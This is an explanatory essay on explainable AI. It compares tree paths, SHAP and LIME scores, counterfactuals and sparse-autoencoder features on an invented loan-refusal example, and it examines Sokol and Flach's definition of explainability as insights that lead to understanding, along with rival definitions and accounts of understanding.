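# Explainability as understanding, and the problem of explaining AI without a stated goal

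## What explanation methods produce and what they are asked to do

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops methods for making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Most of its work concerns machine-learning models. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function fitted to examples. During training, a program adjusts the numbers inside the function, called parameters, until its outputs are close to the known answers in past data. The trained model then takes facts about a new case, called input features, and outputs a prediction. Some models have so many parameters that nobody can read them and work out why the model made a given prediction. An explanation method is a procedure that takes a model, and often one of its predictions, and produces information meant to help a person, called the explainee, understand the model or the prediction.

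Take an imaginary bank that decides on personal loans with a model of three input features: the applicant's yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of pounds, and the number of years in the current job. Training on past loans has produced the formula

score = income − debt + 2 × years in job

and the bank lends to anyone who scores 45 or more. One applicant earns £30,000, owes £8,000 and has held the same job for four years. The score is 30 − 8 + 8 = 30, and the bank refuses. The average applicant earns £40,000, owes £5,000 and has six years in the job, which makes 47 points.

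Anyone who saw the formula could check all this by hand, but the bank keeps it secret from the applicant, and that is enough to make it a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term both for proprietary functions and for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend.

### Four explanations of one refusal

The bank could replace its formula with a model that people can read, such as a decision tree, which is a branching series of tests, each on one input feature. Trained on the same past loans, a small tree might first test whether income is at least £45,000. Applicants who earn that much get the loan if they owe less than £10,000, and those who earn less get it only if they have spent at least twelve years in the same job. The refused applicant earns less than £45,000 and has spent only four years in the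 same job, which leads to a refusal. This path through the tree is the whole computation, so it needs no further explanation. Readers can still misinterpret the tree, however. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, cite evidence that people without technical training assume the first test is the most important.

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its importance to the output. The most common examples in this literature are LIME and SHAP. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a weighted sum to those outputs, with the copies nearest the original counting most. The weights in that sum are the scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which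 measures how much the expected prediction changes when a feature's value becomes known, and averages that change over every order in which the features could become known.

For the loan, SHAP starts from the average score of 47, which is the expected score before anything is known about the applicant. An income of 30 instead of 40 lowers it to 37. A debt of 8 instead of 5 lowers it to 34, and four years in the job instead of six, at two points a year, lowers it to 30. The SHAP scores are −10 for income, −3 for debt and −4 for years in the job, which add up to the 17-point gap between this applicant and the average. Taking the features in a different order would give the same numbers here, because the formula is a plain sum. Lundberg and Lee show that for any such model, if the features vary independently, each score is the feature's weight times its distance from the average. LIME, if it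 worked from small changes to the same three numbers, would recover the weights, which are 1, −1 and 2. These describe how another thousand pounds or another year would change the score, without comparing the applicant to the average.

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, use almost exactly this case as their illustration, in which an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. Their general form lists the actual values of the variables and other values that would have changed the score, with everything else held constant. Ideally the change is as small as possible. They add that several counterfactuals may help more than the single nearest one, since some facts about a person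 are easier to change than others. In the example, seven and a half more years in the job would also be enough, but paying off the debt would not, because it raises the score only to 38.

The counterfactual explanation and the feature attribution are both correct about the same refusal, and an applicant who confused them would be worse off. SHAP attributes 10 of the 17 missing points to income, but earning £10,000 more a year would only raise the score to 40, and the bank would still refuse.

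The fourth kind of explanation describes the inside of a neural network, a model made of many simple connected units called neurons. The loan formula has no inside worth describing, so suppose the bank passes the whole application, including the covering letter, to a large language model, which is a neural network trained on text. Looking at neurons one by one doesn't help much. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* that a single neuron was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's internal activity from a large stock of patterns, only a few of which may be active at a time. Researchers hope that each pattern will match one recognisable concept.

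Researchers also call these patterns features, though they are internal to the network and nobody chose or named them. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), a paper on language models in finance, describes the usual way of labelling them, in which another AI model examines the texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a label, such as "references to London". The paper applies labelled features to credit risk and bias. For the refused applicant, this method might produce a short list of labels with "irregular employment" near the top. Such a list would suggest that the network had represented something about the applicant's working life. Finding out whether the refusal depended on it would take an experiment, such as suppressing the feature and seeing whether the prediction changes.

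### Post-hoc explanations and inherently interpretable models

The small decision tree is an inherently interpretable model, simple enough for people to follow directly. LIME, SHAP, counterfactual explanations and sparse autoencoders all give post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces for a finished model. Rudin thinks that high-stakes decisions should not rest on black boxes with post-hoc explanations attached. She argues that an explanation that was completely faithful, meaning that it reflected exactly what the model does, would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. A post-hoc explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If people know that it is wrong in a tenth of cases but not which ones, they have little reason to rely on it in any of them.

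Rudin's main case is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. A stand-in model can closely match another model's predictions while using different features.

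This argument applies most strongly to explanations that substitute for the model, as ProPublica's did. Ribeiro and colleagues claim only that LIME's weighted sum holds near a single case. The statement that £45,000 would have secured the loan is exactly true of the bank's formula, though it leaves out nearly everything about how the formula works.

People usually defend black-box models by saying that they predict better than interpretable ones. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha include a graph, which they call notional, with deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. Rudin objects that the graph is not based on data, and reports the opposite experience from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The competing algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset, but interpreting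 the results and then repairing the data brought significant improvements.

Rudin's claim is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities, such as loan applications. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, still prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but accept that nobody knows how to build an interpretable large language model. For language models, post-hoc methods are therefore often the only ones available.

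### The purposes people claim

A purpose here is something an explainee is meant to be able to do with an explanation. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) reviewed about 400 publications and sorted their stated goals under nine headings, from fairness to privacy awareness. Hardly any two papers listed the same goals. Six purposes recur: finding faults, auditing, contesting a decision, changing its outcome, scientific discovery and trust.

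Finding a model's faults is the use of explanations with the clearest demonstration. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training pictures, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and the classifier relied on the snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible basis for its predictions. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which marked the regions behind each prediction. Three now trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change, though hardly all of it.

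An auditor wants to know whether the bank's model breaks a rule, for instance by treating men and women differently. The choice of explanation can hide the answer. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical lender that tells a rejected woman what income, job tenure and loan size would have got her approved, but withholds the shorter counterfactual that she would have got the loan if she were a man.

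Wachter and colleagues treat contesting a decision and getting a better one next time as separate aims. If the applicant really earns £46,000, the counterfactual about income reveals a mistake in the bank's records and gives grounds for a complaint. If the £30,000 is right, the same counterfactual serves as advice, which is useful only if the applicant can raise their income by £15,000 a year.

Scientific discovery means learning about the world from what a model has learned. Sokol and Flach mention AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, but people largely cannot learn from its skill because they cannot see how it works. The bank might likewise hope to learn what makes borrowers repay, but an explanation of the model is not enough to show this. Martens and colleagues point out that "why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from why the applicant is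 not creditworthy, since a model can predict well from features that do not cause the outcome.

Trust is the most ambiguous purpose on the list. In the husky experiment, LIME was useful because it reduced trust in an untrustworthy classifier, and Gunning and Aha accordingly write of users who "appropriately trust" a system. But a bank that wants fewer complaints may be satisfied with explanations that raise trust regardless of the model's quality. When Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, 58.8% gave enhancing trust as a goal, and the same share wanted to understand patterns in their data. Debugging followed at 52.9%, and only 8.8% mentioned regulatory compliance.

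### From MYCIN to language models

Several of these purposes are as old as the field. MYCIN, a program built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised physicians on infections by chaining together if-then rules. Its developers recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that its explanations began as a debugging command that displayed the current rule in program code. They saw that physicians could use the same display in English, and expanded it into two commands, WHY and HOW. In an example from *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, a physician who typed WHY when the program requested a fact was shown the rule that needed the fact and the conditions already established. Many such expert systems disappointed, according to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), and two researchers in the 1980s called the belief that replaying a program's steps is enough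 the "Recap as explanation myth". Work on explaining neural networks was under way by the 1990s. DARPA announced its programme in 2016 and launched it in May 2017. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and their explanations had to be judged by how they helped human users. Attention has since moved towards language models. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), researchers used sparse autoencoders to split a layer of 512 neurons in a small model into more than 4,000 features. They later reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread that they had scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Of 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 31% were on concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders, and 18% were on feature attribution.

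### Two open questions

Explanation methods produce outputs as different as a path through a tree, three numbers, a sentence about £45,000 and a label on an internal feature. Sokol and Flach define explainability as insights that lead to understanding, so whether any of these outputs is an explanation depends on the person receiving it as well as the method. Some critics think nobody can tell whether an explanation has worked unless the method has a stated purpose. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of people who use these methods, 44.1% of respondents named not knowing how to check an explanation's quality as a difficulty in their work, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

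## Explainability defined as insights that lead to understanding

Sokol and Flach define explainability as "insights that lead to understanding" in a paper published in 2021 and revised in 2022. They borrow the idea from the social sciences, where many authors hold that the role of an explanation is to produce understanding. They also chose this definition because it sets a standard for judging explanation methods. If a method is supposed to lead to understanding, researchers should test whether the people who receive its output understand the system.

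The word "understand" was already common in the field. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, counted the words in definitions from 100 papers that reported user studies. Among the words that state a goal, "understand" was the most common in definitions of explanation (7 occurrences), explainability (9) and XAI (15). This count shows only that authors mention understanding, whereas Sokol and Flach complain that few make it central.

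### Sorting the vocabulary

Sokol and Flach list 17 terms that researchers often use interchangeably, from "transparency" and "intelligibility" to "evidence" and "cause". They sort most of these terms into three groups, arranged around explainability.

- Properties of a system, which enable it to convey information, either directly or through a separate method: observability, transparency, explicability, intelligibility, comprehensibility, understandability, interpretability, simulatability and explicitness.
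- Roles that the information can serve: justification, rationalisation, insight, evidence and reason.
- Actions that people take with the information: they reason about a system's behaviour, make sense of it, rationalise it, justify it, interpret it or comprehend it.

If the bank from the loan example publishes its formula, its model becomes transparent, which is a property. The statement that a debt of £8,000 took eight points off the score has the role of a reason for the refusal. An applicant who works out from it that paying off the debt would raise the score only to 38 is reasoning about the model, which is an action. Each of these can occur without leading to the next. The bank may publish a formula that nobody reads, and an applicant may read it and not understand it. Sokol and Flach illustrate this with an object falling from a table. Everyone can see it fall, but how well they understand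 the fall depends on how much physics they know.

They deny that simulatability amounts to understanding. Simulatability means that a person can work through a model's steps by hand, and people can do that without grasping what the steps achieve. They would also reserve "cause" for findings from a causal model and use "reason" for anything inferred only from observing a system's behavior.

Sokol and Flach's grouping of these terms is imprecise. They list "justification" as a role and "justify" as an action, but the two differ mostly in that one is a noun and the other a verb. They classify comprehensibility and understandability as properties of the system, although by their own account comprehension depends on the explainee. Transparency fits that group best, and it is the only term from the group that they use in their formula.

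### The formula

Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Background Knowledge)

A brace under the right-hand side of the formula is labelled "understanding". The formula is shorthand and isn't meant for calculation. The vertical bar can be read as "given", as in probability theory. The formula means that understanding comes from reasoning about transparent information on a system, given what the explainee already knows.

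*Transparency* here covers any information about how the system works, including what a post-hoc method extracts from a black box. It comes in degrees.

*Background knowledge* includes knowledge of machine learning and knowledge of the subject. A reader needs some of both to understand even the bank's short formula. It gives two points for each year in the job and one point for each thousand pounds of income, but this doesn't mean that years matter twice as much as income, because a year and a thousand pounds are not comparable units. Sokol and Flach therefore say that a reader of such a model needs to know about the scale of the features and the effect of correlations between them. If the information does not match what the explainee knows, the explanation method has to translate it. With images, a method can refer to whole patches of a picture instead of single pixels.

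*Reasoning* can take many forms, such as deduction from facts, causal reasoning or comparison with similar cases. Either the explainee or the explainer can do it, and the explainer may be a computer program.

The formula does not quite match the definition "insights that lead to understanding". A method can deliver insights, but Sokol and Flach describe the formula as defining a process. If explainability is a process, no output of LIME or SHAP can amount to it, because somebody still has to reason about the scores. Their longest version of the definition, in the paper's abstract, also describes a process. It adds a specific context and a selected group of explainees, neither of which has its own symbol in the formula.

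### A shallow tree and a deep one

Sokol and Flach use decision trees to show that a model can be transparent without being explainable. The small loan tree has three tests and four end points, called leaves. It is transparent because the whole computation is visible. It is also explainable to a loan officer who knows to start at the top and take one branch at each test, and who knows what the bank counts as existing debt. Readers who assume that the first test is the most important have the same information but form a false belief.

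Now suppose the bank trains a much larger tree on the same past loans, with twelve tests on every path. Each further test doubles the number of branches, so the tree has 2¹² = 4,096 leaves. The bank publishes the whole tree, and each test is as simple as before, so the large tree is as transparent as the small one. But hardly anyone could tell from it how the bank treats, for example, high earners with large debts. Sokol and Flach conclude that a tree loses its explanatory power as it grows, because many explainees can no longer process its structure.

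The refused applicant could still trace a single path. With only three features, the twelve tests on it reduce to one range per feature, perhaps an income between £28,000 and £32,000, a debt between £6,000 and £9,000, and between three and five years in the job. This explanation is correct and short, but the applicant learns only that the bank refuses people who are almost identical to them. To find out what would have changed the decision, they would have to compare their leaf with the other 4,095.

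A program can make that comparison. Sokol and Flach suggest searching the tree for a similar case with a different outcome, for example in a leaf that shares a parent with the applicant's leaf, so that the two paths differ only at the last test. Suppose that test is whether the applicant has spent at least five years in the job, and the applicant has spent four. A past applicant in the neighbouring leaf, with an income of £31,000, a debt of £8,000 and five years in the job, got the loan. The program reports that one more year in the job would have been enough. This counterfactual explanation leaves the tree as transparent as it was, but the applicant can follow it without seeing the tree because the program has done most of the reasoning.

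The smallest change that would get an applicant a loan isn't always the one that leads to a neighbouring leaf, even though neighbouring leaves are easy to find. If the first test splits applicants at an income of £45,000, people who earn £44,900 and £45,100 end up in opposite halves of the tree. A more thorough search would work out the smallest change needed to reach each leaf that leads to a loan, then pick the smallest of these. A computer can do this almost instantly for 4,096 leaves, but somebody has to decide how many pounds count as the same size of change as one year.

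Sokol and Flach describe this kind of search as restoring the explainability of a deep tree. That seems too generous, because the applicant now understands something about one refusal but no more about the tree than before. The five-word definition doesn't specify what the explainee is supposed to understand, so it doesn't distinguish between understanding the refusal and understanding the tree.

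### Rival definitions

Some published definitions are circular. One of Sokol and Flach's examples is "something is explainable when we can interpret it". To apply this to the deep tree, we would first have to know whether anyone can interpret it. Another example, "interpretable systems are explainable if their operations can be understood by humans", mentions understanding and would exclude the deep tree for most people, but it still relies on a prior notion of an interpretable system. In Zhang and colleagues' count, "interpretable" is still among the most frequent goal words in definitions of both explainability and XAI.

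Other authors define explainability through a list of desired properties. In one version, an explanation must be interpretable, meaning clear and parsimonious, and must have fidelity, meaning it is complete and sound. A printout of the deep tree has perfect fidelity because it is the model, and each test in it is clear. It fails only on parsimony, and the list doesn't specify how many tests are too many. Any sensible limit would depend on the reader, so this definition can't leave out the audience either. Sokol and Flach object more generally that an explanation can have all the properties on such a list without improving anyone's comprehension.

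*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) attempts a better definition. It calls a model explainable if the model has an explanation that is accurate, is in a language its audience understands, and fulfils its purpose. It also offers a structural test for inherent explainability. Someone divides the model into parts, states what each part does, gives evidence for each statement, and does the same for how the parts combine. In a decision tree, each path is a part, and the paths combine so that exactly one applies to any case.

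The deep tree, with its 4,096 paths, seems to pass this test. Yet Merry and colleagues reject a similar result for a weighted sum of 10,000 features. Someone could document every weight, but they call the resulting statement "explanatorily vacuous" because it would not help most audiences understand the predictions. They do not extend this complaint to large trees, though it applies equally well. In both cases the requirement about the audience excludes the model, and the structural test adds little.

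Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainability relative to an audience, as the information a model supplies so that these people can easily follow how it works. They consider interpretability a passive characteristic of the model, whereas explainability is active and covers anything done with the intent of clarifying how the model works. This wording has a weakness, because if intent is enough, a bank that publishes all 4,096 leaves of the deep tree in order to be clear has an explainable model, even if no applicant can use them. Sokol and Flach's definition requires the attempt to succeed.

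Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also apply their own definition unevenly. They describe how a decision tree passes through three levels of transparency as it grows. A person can simulate a small tree in full, understand only the parts of a larger one, and follow only the general procedure of the largest, with mathematical tools. Yet in their summary of model types, they mark post-hoc analysis as "not needed" for decision trees, regardless of size or audience, while accepting that non-expert audiences may need it for linear models.

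*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) adopts the closest rival definition, which comes from Biran and Cotton: "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". Miller introduces it as a definition of interpretability but treats interpretability and explainability as the same thing. The definition works well for the deep tree because it makes explainability a matter of degree, so explainability can decline gradually as the tree grows, without a cut-off. Under this definition, explainability also depends on the observer.

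Sokol and Flach dislike the word "cause" in it, for the reason already given. But Miller recommends Halpern and Pearl's formal account, in which a cause is roughly a minimal set of facts without which the outcome would not have occurred. Having spent only four years in the job is a cause in this sense, because changing four to five turns the refusal into a loan. Anyone with the tree can check this by rerunning it with the changed input. Sokol and Flach's warning matters more for claims about the world, such as the claim that short employment causes people to default.

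In practice, the two definitions differ in scope. Biran and Cotton's covers the causes of single decisions. Only Sokol and Flach's is wide enough to include a regulator's question about how the tree treats people with large debts, since that question isn't about the cause of any decision.

### Explanation without understanding

Some people argue that an explanation doesn't have to make anyone understand the thing explained. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that even very complex neural networks are explainable in the same sense as any other scientific phenomenon. They apply four established accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science. Under the oldest, the deductive-nomological account, an explanation is a sound deduction of the thing to be explained from facts and at least one general law. Their example is an 18-layer network that classifies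 the density of breast tissue in mammograms. Its classification of an image follows from all its weights and connections, together with the numbers that represent the image.

The deep loan tree is explainable in the same way. Its 4,095 tests and the applicant's three numbers together entail the refusal. A larger tree makes the deduction longer, but it is still a deduction. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that added complexity never makes a thing less explainable, though it can make the explanation harder to understand. They use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. Searching for a neighbouring leaf would be an interpretation, and a local one because it covers only some of the cases that the original explanation covers.

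Erasmus and colleagues expect the objection that an explanation nobody understands is no explanation. They answer that a person cannot understand something without having an explanation of it, as philosophers of understanding mostly agree, but it doesn't follow that a person who fails to understand has no explanation. People often give correct explanations that they do not understand, and Erasmus and colleagues think this is a normal part of learning.

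Much of this disagreement is about words, since both sides could agree on every fact about the deep tree. What Erasmus and colleagues call explainable is roughly what Sokol and Flach call transparent, and what they call interpretation resembles Sokol and Flach's reasoning. The choice of words still matters, because if every network with recorded weights is explainable, the term no longer distinguishes models that people can make sense of from those they cannot, and a bank could meet a duty to explain its refusals by posting 4,095 tests on its website. Erasmus and colleagues foresee that readers may object to counting so many unsatisfying cases as explanations.

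Their view does have the advantage of requiring explanations to be accurate, while Sokol and Flach's five-word definition has no such requirement. A false but satisfying story about the refusal might leave the applicant feeling that everything was clear. Sokol and Flach can exclude that story only by saying that anyone who believes it does not really understand, and their definition does not establish that.

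### Adding a goal

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) combines several earlier definitions from software engineering into one. It defines an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to a person's understanding of something, in a context and with a goal. The person represents a target group and has the knowledge and abilities typical of it. The thing to be understood, called the explanandum, can be a whole system or one aspect of it.

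This fills the gap the deep tree example showed. For the refused applicant, the information is the sentence about one more year in the job, the explanandum is the refusal, the context is the bank's letter, and the goal is to get the loan next time. If the explanandum were the whole tree, the same sentence would contribute almost nothing.

The phrase "contributes to" also makes the definition easier to satisfy. An earlier definition by Köhl and colleagues requires that the information make any representative of the group understand. Leue and colleagues prefer the weaker wording because people seldom clear something up in a single message, and usually go back and forth until the explainee has heard enough. Under this wording, an explanation can partially succeed, whereas Sokol and Flach's "lead to" leaves it unclear whether it can.

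The goal affects which information is worth giving. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the tree penalises people who have returned from a career break. The sentence about one more year may help the auditor understand this refusal, but for the audit they need to know how time in the job affects decisions across thousands of leaves. Sokol and Flach also note in their discussion that an engineer debugging a model needs a different explanation from a person whose loan application has failed, but they don't include the goal in the formula.

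Still, the added goal changes less than one might expect, because Leue and colleagues do not require the explanation to achieve the goal and place almost no restriction on what the goal may be. In their running example, a smart coffee machine, the possible goals include consumer satisfaction and trust, and a company could pursue either without caring whether its customers understand anything. Merry and colleagues are stricter and consider a model explainable only if the explanation's purpose is met, but they concede that their framework does not specify how to find out whether an explanation is useful.

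Leue and colleagues' final definition is stricter, requiring that the information be "provably correct" and "measurably" contribute to understanding. The neighbouring-leaf sentence would meet the first condition, because anyone can check it against the tree. LIME's scores would be harder to prove correct, since they come from an approximation. Sokol and Flach are less strict about accuracy. They point to maps of underground railways, which are easier to use because they misrepresent distances. One could answer that such a map is correct about the order of the stations, which is all that passengers need from it, but then whether an explanation is correct depends on its goal.

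The stricter version has little support. It rests on an analysis of requirements from earlier papers and on two imagined scenarios at a road junction. In one, an ambulance driver needs reliable directions. Leue and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation need not be correct or measurable, but they include both requirements because they consider explanations based on false information undesirable.

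### Does any model have explainability outright?

If explainability depends on understanding, and understanding depends on the person, the same loan tree is explainable to the loan officer but not to the applicant. Nobody can then call a model explainable without saying who it is explainable to. This is awkward for a bank that has to choose a model before it meets its applicants, and for a regulator who wants a rule that applies to everyone.

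Sokol and Flach accept the premise. They compare the quality of an explanation to beauty, which is in the eye of the beholder, and doubt that any single representation could satisfy every group of explainees. They also regard opacity as a spectrum on which a system's position depends partly on who is looking. They conclude that developers must design for an audience. A doctor, for example, can describe a diagnosis to colleagues in terms of test results and to the patient in terms of symptoms. Where developers cannot know in advance what an explainee knows, Sokol and Flach recommend a dialogue in which the explainee can ask for more detail or dispute an answer. They admit that the alternative, modeling each person's background knowledge, is very hard.

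Sokol and Flach also cite evidence that a model's type does not by itself determine how explainable it is. Bell and colleagues ran experiments in two areas of public policy and found that interpretable models were not necessarily more explainable to people than black boxes. This counts against treating explainability as something that small trees have and neural networks lack. It is weaker evidence about understanding because, as Sokol and Flach warn, people may judge a model explainable merely because it comes with an explanation.

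Their answer to the objection is good but limited. Explainability can depend on the audience without being a matter of opinion. Whether loan officers can correctly say what the deep tree would do with a new applicant is a question of fact, and they may be wrong about their own ability. Leue and colleagues refer to a representative of a target group, which makes the claim easier to test, since a bank can test its model on typical loan officers instead of all of them. Merry and colleagues also fit their explanation to an audience. They explain PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk with 12 predictors that doctors use in New Zealand, to academics with experience of predictive models, and they expect that clinicians and patients would need other explanations. The drawbacks are that "explainable" is incomplete until someone names the audience, and that people who differ from the typical member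 of their group may be left without an explanation that works for them.

### The burden on the word "understanding"

A harder objection is that the definition replaces one unclear word, "explainability", with another, "understanding". Researchers who disagreed about whether a model was explainable could still disagree about whether anyone understands it. Sokol and Flach concede that assessing an explanation requires first specifying what it means to attain understanding.

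They distinguish understanding from knowledge with the example of a student who memorises a textbook and passes the exam, but then cannot solve a related problem. They propose testing explainees with questions, as teachers test pupils, partly because people tend to overestimate how much they understand. They also separate functional understanding, which is enough to use a thing, from structural understanding, which includes how and why it works. Someone with a functional understanding of a light switch knows that flipping it turns on the bulb, while someone with a structural understanding also knows about the electrical circuit. The definition does not state which kind of understanding an explanation has to produce. Leue and colleagues equate understanding with having one or more abilities related to it, but they do not specify which abilities count or how many are enough.

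The refused applicant, for example, has read that a fifth year in the job would have secured the loan. They can repeat this correctly and act on it by waiting a year before applying again, but they would not know whether five years would still be enough with a debt of £12,000.

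## What it takes to understand a model

The applicant who can only repeat that a fifth year in the job would have secured the loan knows something true about the deep tree, but most people would hesitate to say that they understand it. Sokol and Flach's definition needs a firmer basis than this intuition, and researchers have not agreed on one. The manifesto *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) lists finding a useful account of understanding among the field's open problems. Researchers even disagree about whether an explanation must be true to provide understanding.

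People easily mistake other things for understanding a model, such as knowing facts about it, being able to work out its outputs by hand, or feeling that they understand it.

### Knowing the facts

Sokol and Flach's student who memorises a textbook has plenty of correct facts but still fails at a related problem. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), the philosopher Andrés Páez describes a similar case with a single fact. He imagines a person who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth but has never thought about how. This person knows why the earth is warming, but Páez denies that they understand why, because they cannot say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or after a volcanic eruption as large as Krakatoa's in 1883.

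This person doesn't grasp how the facts depend on each other. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) describes understanding as knowledge of such dependence, which lets people infer correctly what would happen if something changed. Someone who had memorised the bank's decisions on a thousand past applicants would know more facts about its formula than someone who had learned only that a year in the job counts as much as £2,000 of income. But only the second person could advise the refused applicant about a new job that pays £10,000 more. The applicant would lose eight points for the four years in the current job and gain ten for income, so the score would rise from 30 to 32.

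An explainee who has memorised enough cases might answer a question correctly without understanding the model. Questions can therefore distinguish understanding from memory only if the explainee could not have prepared the answers.

### Following the steps

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published a thought experiment known as the Chinese Room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person uses the rulebook to look up the characters by shape and copy out a reply. The answers are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the person understands none of it. Searle wanted to show that running a program is not enough for understanding. Sokol and Flach use it to make the narrower point that people can carry out a process correctly without understanding it.

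A bank clerk could be in the same position. Suppose the bank gives the clerk a card that says to take the first number on a form, subtract the second, add twice the third, and approve the form if the result is at least 45. Nobody tells the clerk what the numbers mean. The clerk will get every decision right, including those on applicants unlike any before. But if the third number is the applicant's years in a job, the clerk will not notice that an entry of 400 must be a mistake.

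Labeling the boxes would solve most of this problem for the short formula, but not for the deep tree. A clerk could trace the tree's paths one by one and still not see the bank's general policy.

The Chinese Room is hard to reconcile with Sokol and Flach's proposal to assess understanding by questioning people. Searle's room answers every question correctly, so if it does not understand Chinese, correct answers cannot prove understanding. Ylikoski takes nearly the opposite view, that understanding is an ability and that people rightly judge it by performance, whatever goes on inside the person.

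Ylikoski's view is more practical for testing explanations. Searle's room needs a rulebook that covers every possible conversation, and no applicant or auditor has memorized one. Someone who answers varied and unexpected questions without notes has almost certainly connected the facts. But the clerk's case shows that the tester should first take the card away, or ask a question that can't be answered from it.

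### The feeling of understanding

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments in 2002 on how well people judge their own understanding. They first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study on the same subject, reports that participants then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of the items, participants wrote a step-by-step account of the mechanism, answered a question that required knowing how the item worked, and read an expert's explanation. Ylikoski reports that they rated their initial knowledge again after each of these stages.

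The ratings dropped sharply from one stage to the next, and many participants were surprised at how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. But people judged fairly accurately how well they knew national capitals, film plots and how to cook pasta, so general overconfidence cannot be the whole cause.

Keil suggested several causes. People may mistake what they can see in an object for knowledge they hold in memory. They may know what a car's brakes are for and assume they also know how the brake lines and pads work. They also rarely have to explain such things, and an explanation has no obvious end point that they could check their knowledge against. A chart of SHAP scores could encourage the first two mistakes, because it stays in view while people read it and summarises a model at a high level.

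Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people without technical training. They gave 40 participants in supervised sessions and 107 online workers a spreadsheet-like interface with SHAP-based explanations. Participants used explanations of single predictions to work out how the whole model behaved. They rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined it.

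Some explanations seem clear because readers do not notice what is missing. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports that participants found an explanation easiest when they understood what it stated but did badly on questions about what it left unspecified. For example, the three SHAP scores for the refused applicant do not show what would happen to someone with twice the debt. A reader who assumes they do will find them simpler than one who notices the gap.

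People can also understand more than they feel they do. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes a case in which explanations showing a model's inner workings improved people's measured understanding but did not significantly improve how well they felt they understood. Asking people whether an explanation was clear therefore can't replace testing what they can do with it.

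### Functional and structural mental models

Sokol and Flach take their distinction between functional and structural understanding from earlier work by Kulesza and colleagues on mental models, which are people's internal pictures of how something works. In the light-switch example, a person with a functional model can do little when the bulb stays dark except flip the switch again. A person with a structural model knows that current heats the bulb's filament, so they can suspect a broken filament or a loose wire, and apply the same idea to a torch.

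People can easily mistake a functional model for a structural one. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a wireless speaker usually wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Because the same words cover both meanings, people who can operate a device may conclude they know how it works.

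A loan applicant mostly needs a functional model. They need to know which facts counted, in which direction and by how much, at least for changes they could realistically make. This is enough to plan a new application or spot a wrong figure in the bank's records. They do not need to know how the bank fitted its formula to past loans.

An auditor needs a functional model that covers all applicants. Suppose people returning from a career break get fewer loans. The bank might be penalising their short time in the job, or they might have lower incomes. The auditor can often find out which by changing one input at a time. When many inputs interact, there are too many combinations to try, so the auditor also needs some structural knowledge of how the model combines them. Páez adds a legal reason for this, which is that a model's past accuracy is not enough to establish who is to blame when it makes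 a harmful and unexpected decision.

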